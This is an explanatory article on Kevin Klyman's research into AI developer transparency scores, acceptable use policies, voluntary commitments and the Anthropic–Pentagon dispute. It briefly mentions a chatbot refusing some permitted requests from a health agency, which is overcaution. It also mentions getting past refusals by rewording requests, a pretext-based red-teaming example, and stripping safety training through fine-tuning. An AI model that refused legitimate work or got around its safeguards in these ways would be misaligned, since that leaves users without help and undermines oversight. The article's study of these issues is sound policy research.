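# Kevin Klyman's work on AI transparency, acceptable use policies, open models and independent evaluation

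## Who Kevin Klyman is and what his research asks

Kevin Klyman is an AI policy researcher. He did most of his work on AI companies at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and he began a role at Google in October 2025. His research focuses on what people outside an AI company can find out about its models and who decides what others may do with them.

The companies have a large advantage on both counts. Someone chatting with an AI system cannot see what text it learned from, or how many people the company has suspended for breaking its rules. The company also writes those rules. "Developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use," Klyman wrote in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Earlier technologies were easier for outsiders to observe. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed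 out that people can use a search engine without an account and read many social media posts by strangers. A prominent AI model usually requires an account, and only the person who asked sees the answer, so the company has more control over who can examine the model.

### The basic terms

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on a broad range of data that people can adapt to many tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, can draft a cover letter and fix a spreadsheet formula. This breadth also makes the models hard to regulate. As Klyman noted, a foundation model can in principle produce any type of content, so blocking one bad use is harder than it would be for a product with one purpose.

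The *developer* is the organisation that builds the model. If a travel agency uses GPT-4 to run the chat window on its booking site, OpenAI is the developer, the agency has deployed the model, and the customer is the user.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define an *open model* as one whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and whoever holds them can run the model. Meta's Llama 2 is open, so a hobbyist can download it and run it at home. GPT-4 is *closed*, so the hobbyist can only send it questions through OpenAI or one of its partners. The developer of an open model need not release its code or training data, and the licence may still forbid some uses. But the developer does give up control. OpenAI can cut off a customer, while Meta cannot recall copies of Llama 2 that are already on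 other people's machines. Kapoor and colleagues call this two-way split "reductive, but useful", which seems fair, since real releases vary widely in who gets access and on what conditions.

*Terms of service* are the legal rules a company imposes on its users, such as the agreement people accept when they open a chatbot account. These terms normally make the company's list of forbidden uses binding. A user who does something on the list breaks the agreement, and the company can close their account or sue.

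*Red teaming* means trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its flaws. A tester might tell a chatbot that she is a locksmith who has lost her tools, then ask how to get through a stranger's front door. In computer security, a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker. Longpre and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for outsiders who test systems already on the market, with or without the company's consent. Testing without consent causes a lot of trouble because the tester's question looks the same as one a burglar would ask.

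### Career

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Kevin Klyman* page at Stanford gives the fullest account of Klyman's early career. He earned degrees from the University of California, Berkeley, in political science and in applied mathematics with a concentration in computer science. His thesis on Chinese foreign policy won a prize for the top paper in international relations. He also worked for the mayor of Berkeley, drafting local legislation.

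Much of his early work was in human rights and international development. At Human Rights Watch he helped document war crimes in Syria and Yemen from publicly available material, and he co-wrote a report on the illegal use of cluster munitions. For the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots he directed research on countries' policies towards autonomous weapons. That research involved collecting and comparing many written positions, much as he later did with AI developers' rules.

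Klyman led work on national AI strategies at United Nations Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's AI laboratory, where he also helped develop an assessment of the risks, harms and benefits of algorithmic systems. At the UN Foundation's Digital Impact Alliance, he built a database for judging how ready countries are for digital investment. According to his Freeman Spogli Institute biography, the whole UN system now uses the assessment and the World Bank uses the database. People usually supply their own biographies, so these claims about influence deserve more caution than the list of jobs, which other institutions repeat.

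He then held several academic posts at once. At Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security, he led technology research for the Avoiding Great Power War Project. At Stanford he researched foundation models while studying for a master's in international policy, in the class of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists also lists him as a law degree candidate at Harvard. He was also a visiting fellow at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), whose *Kevin Klyman* page lists his subjects as AI, data protection and US-China competition.

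Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, that Klyman began a role at Google in October 2025. They add that the team had finalised all scores before then, that he took no part in the project afterwards, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. These precautions matter because Google is one of the 13 companies in the Index. Bommasani is also one of the paper's eight authors, so his review was not an outside audit.

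Wan and colleagues do not give Klyman's job title, and papers released since then list other affiliations. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from January, lists him at Stanford. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a March study of conversations between people and chatbots, lists him at the Belfer Center with a Stanford email address. Researchers often keep the affiliation under which they did the work, so neither listing is good evidence that he has left Google. As of December 2026, the Google role is his latest documented job, and no announcement of a later move has surfaced.

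### *The Great Tech Rivalry*

Klyman's best-known work from before the Stanford papers is *The Great Tech Rivalry* (2021), written with colleagues including the lead author, Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar known for his book on whether China and the United States can avoid war. It compared the two countries' progress over 20 years in six technologies: AI, 5G mobile networks, quantum information science, semiconductors, biotechnology and green energy. It claimed that China had already become number one in some of these technologies and, on current trajectories, would overtake the United States in others within a decade.

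The verdicts varied widely by field. Allison and colleagues judged that the United States was years behind China in rolling out 5G infrastructure. They judged China to be ahead in quantum communication but still catching up in quantum computing. The United States still dominated semiconductors, though they thought China might soon catch up in making and designing chips. In biotechnology, seven of the ten most valuable life sciences companies were American, but Chinese researchers had moved ahead in CAR T-cell therapy, which treats cancer with modified immune cells. Americans had invented most of the new green energy technology, but China had become its leading manufacturer, user and exporter.

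They agreed with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI. They cited market figures, such as WeChat Pay's 900 million users in China against Apple Pay's 44 million in the United States. They also noted that China had overtaken the United States in total AI citations in 2020 and had six times as many patent publications in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. But they conceded that half of the world's top AI talent worked for American companies, and that American researchers won far more best-paper awards at the major conferences. They concluded that China had the advantage if the next decade was mostly about putting AI to use, but that the United States did if it was about breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware.

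A serious objection is that so much of the AI verdict traces back to Schmidt. He supplied the headline phrase, and one of the two sources for it is an article he wrote with Allison. He is also the first of the key sources for the AI section, one of the six external reviewers, and the former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose warning about China appears near the end of the section. Allison and colleagues disclosed all of this and said that the reviewers bore no responsibility for the result. Still, a reader who treats these as independent sources will overcount the support for the verdict. The statistics do not depend on Schmidt, but many of them measure scale. For example, the number of people who pay by phone depends heavily on a country's population and on whether people there already carried credit cards.

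Five years on, the strongest public AI models are American and the Chinese ones are close behind, so the description of China as a "peer competitor" has held up reasonably well. China has not taken a general lead in AI, though the forecast's ten years run to 2031. The large models that now dominate the field are arguably the kind of breakthrough that Allison and colleagues expected to favour the United States.

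The United States has meanwhile tried to keep its lead by restricting what China can buy. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, it has widened its export controls from physical chips to related computing and AI technologies, but smuggling and uneven enforcement among allies keep undermining them. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment from the think tank Chatham House, predicts that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. A narrow gap could mean either that the controls failed or that there would be no gap without them.

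### Whose findings these are

Two biographical pages, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Kevin Klyman* and Just Security's *Kevin Klyman*, describe him as the author of *The Great Tech Rivalry* "with Professor Graham Allison". The title page also lists Karina Barbesino and Hugo Yen. Journalists at the time tended to focus on Allison. The South China Morning Post named him as lead author, and Ben-Achour and Conlon (2021) quoted him on the implications in *China could soon surpass U.S. in crucial emerging technologies, report warns*.

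Most of Klyman's later work needs the same care. He is the only author of the acceptable use paper, so its arguments are his own. The 2025 Index has eight authors, and the team credits four of them, including Klyman, with an equal contribution. The paper by Longpre and colleagues, which proposed protections for outside testers, has 23 authors. The one by Kapoor and colleagues has 25, including people who worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, three companies with a stake in open software or open models. Papers with that many authors contain what the whole group was willing to publish, so readers can't tell from them which sentences Klyman wrote or which he would have put more strongly.

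Klyman is eighth of ten authors on the 2026 data transparency paper. In it, Shen and colleagues observe that the Foundation Model Transparency Index lets people compare developers but leaves unclear what specific benefit, such as privacy or copyright protection, each indicator should bring. Klyman and Bommasani are authors of both the paper and the index. The two positions are compatible, since someone can measure disclosure every year and still doubt that it achieves much, but neither can safely be quoted as Klyman's personal opinion.

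He has also written alone for magazines and blogs, and the views in those pieces are his own, though his CITP Blog post on how to promote responsible open models reports lessons from experts at a Princeton-Stanford workshop.

### Three kinds of study

The later papers compare companies more than countries, and they do it in three ways that support different conclusions.

Some of Klyman's papers score companies on how much they disclose. The researchers write a list of yes-or-no tests, check them against what each company has made public, and add up the points. The scores can show how much a company discloses compared with its rivals, or with itself a year earlier. It is harder to tell whether the disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can find out whether a developer got people's consent before training on their data by questioning the model.

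Other studies, including Klyman's paper on acceptable use policies, code documents by reading policies or websites line by line and recording which rules each one contains. This method can show what companies forbid on paper and where they disagree. But enforcement mostly happens out of public view, so users may notice little difference between a strict policy and a lax one.

The remaining papers review existing research and practice and argue for a change, so they can show what is missing and what somebody might do about it. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, found that most past studies of misuse had not measured how much danger open models add to what web search or closed models already allow. Longpre and colleagues drew some of their evidence from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues who test AI systems. Such conversations are a sensible way to find out what worries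 testers, but only a company willing to try a proposed protection can show whether it works.

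## Scoring what AI developers disclose and whether they keep promises

Klyman has worked on all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company out of 100 on how much it publishes about its flagship model. Each point depends on one yes-or-no test, called a transparency indicator. For example, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether each developer disclosed the wages it pays for human work on its training data.

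### How a company gets its score

In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover who uses the model after release, what the company forbids and how it handles problems.

The team first revises the indicators and sends them to outside reviewers. It then asks companies to write a report that addresses all 100 indicators. In 2025 it approached 23 companies, and seven agreed. It considered six others, including Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports itself by searching the companies' websites, technical papers and code repositories. An AI agent searched the same kinds of material, and the researchers checked what it found.

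Two researchers then score every indicator separately and settle their disagreements by discussion. Wan and colleagues report that the scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions in 2025. Each company then sees its scores and has a week to object, point to documents the team missed, or publish something new. This stage raised scores by an average of 9.71 points in 2025, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

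To earn the point for the hardware indicator, for example, a company must disclose both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used to train the model. In 2024 Meta reported 16,000 NVIDIA A100 chips, which covers both. In 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips. That discloses the type but not the amount, because 1,000 chips running for about ten months or 10,000 chips running for about one could both produce that total. The indicator gives no partial credit for disclosing only the type.

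### Three editions

| Edition | Companies | Mean | Top score | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 (IBM) | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

The mean scores rose and then fell sharply, but they are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the team used only information it could find itself. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators. The 100 indicators were the same in both years, so the public did learn more, but some of the improvement came from asking the companies for information.

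In 2025 the team kept only nine of the test's indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and added 55. It also made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically aimed for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

The list of companies also changed. Four newcomers all scored poorly, with DeepSeek at 32, its Chinese rival Alibaba at 26, and xAI and the image generation company Midjourney tied for last at 14. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, so most of the 17-point fall in the mean comes from the change in which companies were scored.

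Still, seven of those nine companies scored lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. The stricter indicators presumably explain some of the losses, but companies also withdrew information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page.

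No 2026 edition had surfaced by early December 2026, so the latest scores still describe the models that were flagships in May 2025.

Companies disclosed least about how they build their models, earning an average of 9.2 of the 34 points for resources. Ten of the 13 gave none of the key facts about environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer said what their models cost, about $10 million and $7-8 million. Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published, at release, tests of the models' risks. Wan and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because good capability results help sell a model, while bad risk results can help someone sue.

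They also argue that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM earned all 34 points that Midjourney and Mistral missed. That may be slightly overstated, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want assurances about training data before they build on a model. This gives IBM a commercial reason for openness that Midjourney lacks. Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee a high score either, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half with open models.

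### Does the index measure transparency?

Lambert, Gyges and Biderman (2023) attacked the index in detail in the month it appeared. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, they argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than transparency. Machine learning researchers usually call a model transparent if its weights, training data and testing procedures are public, because others can then check the work and build on it. By EleutherAI's count, releasing the weights and the data earned only 3 of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had released neither.

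The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from a large research collaboration. The index team had deducted points for missing facts such as the number of people the model affected, which its makers couldn't know because anyone could download and run it. The critics also found answers in the model's published paper that the team had marked as missing. They rescored BLOOM-Z at 85%, but they disclosed that they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had, so their score is hardly neutral. Later evidence does give some support to their complaint about missed documents. In 2025, for an average of 13 indicators per company, the AI agent found relevant information that the human searchers had overlooked. The 2023 team searched by hand, so it probably missed things too, although companies had a chance to point them out.

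The index team does not appear to have published a formal reply. EleutherAI quoted a private message in which the team said that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators, and answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without open weights. Later changes to the index address some of the objections, though open weights are still worth one point. The critics had complained that a developer who rents computers may not know how much energy the machines use. Such a developer can now earn the energy point by saying so and naming the provider that has the figures. The team also had Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, review the 2025 indicators.

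That is part of a wider problem with counting every indicator equally. All 13 companies earned the point for publishing a change log, a list of updates to the model, which counts as much as the point for publishing risk tests. A topic's weight also depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it, so data acquisition is worth 12 points and risks are worth five. The weighting matters most in the middle of the ranking. Google beat Amazon by 41 to 39, but Google earned ten points that Amazon missed, and Amazon earned eight that Google missed. Someone who cared more about Amazon's eight could reasonably rank it above Google. IBM's lead depends much less on the weighting, since it scored at least 75% in every major category.

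Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54, and the other six averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in openness. On six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether the weights are public, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5. This gap is proportionally much narrower than the overall one, which suggests that effort explains much of the rest.

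EleutherAI predicted that the index would become a "mostly pay-to-win game", in which big companies hire staff to write documents just to satisfy its criteria. The prediction has held up only partly. IBM's answers closely follow the format of the examples the team gave companies. But Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third, well ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta, which could afford far more staff. And people who want to know what it costs to build a model can learn something from the $10 million figure IBM published, whatever its motive for publishing it.

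A company earns the point for risk tests by publishing them, even if its model did badly on every one, so a high score does not mean that the model is safe.

### When disclosure changes little

Shen and colleagues, including Klyman, doubt that much of the disclosure governments now require will achieve its aims. They describe three "fallacies" in laws about training data. Many of their examples come from California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data.

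Their first complaint is that such laws often do not require the information needed to achieve their purpose. For example, Google's summary under AB 2013 acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material, but a novelist who reads it still does not know whether Google used her book. She would need a way to check whether a particular work was used, and none of the current policies they examined requires developers to provide one.

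The next problem is enforcement. People often propose "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well real ones work. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of enforcing it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to training on pirated books may face a very expensive copyright suit, so it makes sense for developers to disclose as little as possible.

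Even accurate disclosure may not change what companies do. If every good model was trained on much the same internet data, a customer who dislikes that has no good alternative. Ordinary consumers are also unlikely to read long descriptions of datasets.

The early response to AB 2013 supports much of this. OpenAI and Google posted short, general summaries, and Anthropic posted a more detailed one. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

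The index is still useful. They want disclosure laws to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn technical documents into something consumers can use, and a ranking of companies does roughly that. But their argument weakens the idea that a higher score is good in itself. A higher score matters much more if somebody can use the disclosed information, and more still if somebody can check it.

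### Train-test overlap

Developers can disclose train-test overlap, the extent to which a model was trained on the same data they use to test it. This helps readers interpret the public test results that developers advertise, because a high score may reflect memory more than ability if the model was trained on the questions. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-4, which was tested on problems from the programming site Codeforces and solved all ten from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones.

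The researchers examined the flagship models of 30 developers that had published results on public tests. A model passed if its training data was public, or if the developer had reported the overlap between the training data and those tests and clearly explained its method. Nine models passed, four through open data and five through published analysis. The researchers gave every developer whose model failed a chance to respond, which brought in new information about three models.

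Outsiders can try to detect overlap between training and test data without seeing the training data, for instance by giving a model the start of a test question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. But a developer can train its model not to reveal what it has memorised, so these methods are a poor substitute for the developer's own figures.

The study set a low bar because it did not assess how good each developer's method was. The usual method only looks for identical strings of text in the training data and the test, so it misses reworded or translated questions. A pass therefore shows that a developer reported something meaningful about overlap, but the true overlap could be much larger than the reported figure.

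In the 2025 index, none of the 13 companies earned the point for train-test overlap, though OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had all met the 2024 study's criteria for reporting it. Customers comparing those four companies' 2025 flagship models by test results therefore had little way of knowing how much of the tests the models had memorized. The index covered newer models and used its own criteria, so the result does not prove that the four companies stopped reporting overlap.

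### The EU AI Act, in draft and in force

In June 2023 Klyman and colleagues graded ten model providers against the draft EU AI Act. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that, to their knowledge, this was the first study to score major AI companies in this way. Klyman's group turned the European Parliament's version of the text into a rubric, then used the results to recommend what the companies and the legislators, who were still negotiating, should change. Because the text was a draft, the grades cannot show who complies with the law that eventually passed.

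The final Act's duties for foundation model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires fairly little public disclosure. The main exception is a summary of the training data, which every developer covered by the rules must publish. The EU's AI Office has written a template for it. A voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing more. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had signed the whole code when the team finished its paper, and xAI had signed part of it.

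Penalties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so if that timetable held, fines have been possible for four months. These fines can be far larger than California's. Shen and colleagues put the maximum for larger firms that break the Act's transparency provisions at 3% of annual worldwide turnover. The index team expects the summaries to raise scores on training data, but without a 2026 edition, it isn't yet possible to tell whether they have.

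### Promises to the White House

The Biden administration relied more on promises. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and protect the weights from theft. Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Klyman and two colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

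The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though Apple had only had five months to keep its promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may have kept it without publishing such evidence, since only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public and companies have some good reasons to stay quiet about security.

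A high score can mislead too. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without audio or image models passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House's vague wording also made scoring harder. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their decisions, well below the rate for the 2025 index.

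The study also argues more broadly against relying on companies to govern themselves. A company that signs a voluntary commitment faces no penalty for ignoring it. It can do part of what it promised, or do it in a way that nobody can check, and still look responsible for having signed. Even a willing company may struggle if success depends on its suppliers or competitors acting too. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and work more easily across countries. They would keep such commitments but make them specific, fit them to what each company does, and require a public account of progress, such as a report after six months.

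Their scores support the complaint about monitoring better than they support replacing promises with laws. The study cannot show what the companies would have done without signing, and its authors acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better. AB 2013 is mandatory, but OpenAI and Google met it with a few general sentences. Outside scoring has no legal force, but it seems to have led some companies to disclose more. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

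## Coding the rules that developers and websites write

The White House commitments covered companies' own conduct, but companies also write binding rules for their users. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman compared the rules of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024.

The policies affect the models as well as the users. OpenAI filtered some erotic text out of GPT-4's training data because its policy forbids such content, and it trained the model to refuse certain requests. A model card, a document describing a model's intended uses, may also warn against a use, but ignoring the warning does not breach a contract.

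### From legal text to a table

Klyman started with an existing list of developers and looked for restrictions in each one's terms of service. If he found none that covered the model, he checked the licence of the developer's flagship model, and then any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. Of the 30 developers, 18 kept their flagship models closed and 12 released the weights. Nineteen of the developers were based in the United States and three in China.

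He then read each policy line by line and added every distinct forbidden use to a master list. A ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam", for example, became "spam". On a second pass he checked every line against the full list. He gave a policy a 1 for a category if it used nearly identical language and a 0 otherwise. The resulting table covers 127 forbidden uses and 30 developers.

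The categories came from the policies, so the table records what companies worry about in their own terms. It also depends on one person's judgement about which phrases mean the same thing. The paper describes no second coder, whereas two people score every indicator in the transparency index. Klyman's public data repository gives a slightly different total, 128, which is a reminder that another careful reader could have split the list differently.

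### What developers forbid

| Forbidden use | Policies that name it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Eating disorder content | 4 |

Anthropic named 69 forbidden uses, more than any other developer, and OpenAI and Cohere named 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates, named six.

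A longer list of prohibitions does not necessarily make a policy stricter. All 30 policies forbid content that breaks the law, and more than 40 of the 127 categories cover things that are often illegal, such as fraud and malware. Someone who used a model to help build an illegal bomb would break its developer's rules even if the policy never mentioned weapons. TII's six prohibitions may therefore cover much of what Anthropic spells out.

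That general clause may also explain why more developers name misinformation than child sexual abuse material. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so a developer can rely on the clause to forbid it. A developer that wants to forbid misinformation has to say so, because most false statements are legal. The difference therefore might not support Klyman's suggestion that developers may care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability.

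Open developers listed more forbidden uses on average than closed ones, 24.5 against 20, although they have less power to enforce them. Klyman offers several explanations. Many open developers reuse standard licences with long lists of restrictions. Others have no policy, as with Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok-1, so they aren't counted in the average. An open developer also loses little by adding a rule it will never enforce.

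### How similar are two policies?

Klyman measured similarity with the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of the 127 categories on which two policies agree:

similarity = (uses both forbid + uses neither forbids) ÷ 127

The similarity score can be misleading because it counts two policies as agreeing on every category that neither mentions. If one policy forbids seven uses and another forbids six, with none in common, they disagree on 13 of the 127 categories. Neither mentions the other 114, so their similarity is 114 ÷ 127, or 0.90.

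Seven and six are the actual totals for the developers Together and TII. Klyman lists both, along with Reka, among the developers whose policies are highly similar, and notes that all three forbid relatively few uses. Their scores are weak evidence that they forbid the same things. A better test would divide the number of uses that both policies forbid by the number that at least one forbids. This measure, called the Jaccard index, is zero for the two policies in the example.

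Independent evidence supports some of the other high scores. BigCode and BigScience, two international research coalitions, score above 0.9 and use licences from the same standard family. Baidu and DeepSeek both use wording from Chinese regulations to forbid "subverting state power" and several other things.

The low scores are more reliable, because categories that neither policy mentions can only raise a score. Anthropic and Cohere scored below 0.6, so their policies differed on at least 51 categories. Anthropic's policy had 69 prohibitions and Cohere's had 46, so they shared at most 32. That leaves at least 37 found only in Anthropic's policy and at least 14 found only in Cohere's. Some of these differences may be only in wording, since Klyman counted only near-identical language as a match.

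This supports his main claim, that the rules are fragmented. Amazon Web Services distributes models from both companies, so it would have to enforce different rules for each, or apply the stricter rule to everything. Klyman found little evidence that companies in this position had built the tools to do either. He also argues that people who use several models will struggle to remember which rules apply to each. That is plausible, though it assumes they read the rules.

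### Who decides what is acceptable?

Klyman argues that AI developers write their acceptable use policies without input from users, largely to reduce their legal, political and reputational risks. Social media companies have long had similar power over what people post, and critics accuse them of using it unevenly, in ways that harm minorities and dissidents. He expects AI developers to repeat many of those failures.

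He notes that corporate customers may negotiate looser terms, while individuals cannot. The US military has since pressed Anthropic for looser terms, leading to a dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

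The department wanted the same from every supplier. A January 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

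On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

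So the claim that "developers alone decide" is true for someone with a chatbot account but too strong for a government. Anthropic kept its two rules, but it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If he is right, one developer's refusal affects which company's model the military uses more than it affects what the military does with AI.

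### Rules that developers cannot enforce

Developers of open models have the hardest time enforcing their policies. They usually cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. Klyman explains that they may also have trouble in court, because the restrictions are normally in a copyright licence and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Even if the licence is valid, the developer may have no claim against someone who got the model from another user.

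Klyman thinks the rules may still be useful, because companies that use open models employ lawyers who worry about breaking a licence, and most individuals don't want to generate forbidden content. Both points are reasonable, but his study of policy documents cannot measure how many people comply.

Closed developers have more control, but it is limited. Users can often get around a model's refusals by rewording a request, and some can remove its safety training by training it further through the developer's own service. In the military dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for military work was a "purely contractual limit". Much like a developer that had released its weights, the company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used the model.

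### Bans on training rival models

Developers also use these policies against competitors. In Klyman's sample, six developers forbade customers to train other models on their models' outputs. Another 16 more broadly banned using their models to build a competing service, and eight had neither restriction. He argues that such bans restrict the supply of training data and help concentrate the market. Some developers have relaxed such restrictions. In July 2024, for example, Meta began letting people use Llama 3.1's outputs to improve other models, perhaps to win users.

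Events in 2026 suggest that a ban by itself does little to stop a determined competitor. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers in breach of its terms (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When it banned an account, another took its place, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

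This is one company's account of its rivals, and Anthropic used it to argue for export controls that it already supported. Other evidence is consistent with this account, however. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. Anthropic also blamed operators linked to Alibaba for another such campaign, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

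The bans may still shape the market, as Klyman argued, but partly by holding back the firms that obey them. A start-up that complies loses a cheap source of training data that a rival can still get if it is willing to open fake accounts. DeepSeek itself was one of the 16 developers whose terms, by Klyman's count, forbade customers to build a competing service.

Stronger enforcement might change this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for the claim in its title. If they are right, the crackdown is doing what terms of service alone could not, though its effects will be hard to separate from those of the chip curbs.

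### Responsibility and useful work

A policy also helps a developer shift blame to its users. Meta's Llama licences require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Klyman thinks this may be fair when a user sets out to spread material that promotes self-harm, but makes much less sense when a person in distress asks a chatbot how to hurt herself. She has also broken the rules, but the developer is much better placed to prevent the harm.

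Strict enforcement can also block useful work, including research into the models' flaws. Llama 2's policy forbids uses that risk injury and relate to operating "heavy machinery", a term it doesn't define. Klyman points out that a robotics company might break this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. He also worries about the effect on organisations that try to make drug use less dangerous without demanding that people stop. His Character.AI example is weaker, because that rule covers attempts to buy or sell illegal drugs and would not obviously stop a charity from writing a leaflet about overdoses.

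These cases are hypothetical, but the court record in the Anthropic dispute contains a real one. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A small charity probably wouldn't get that kind of help and would have to find another model.

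### From missing rules to people at risk

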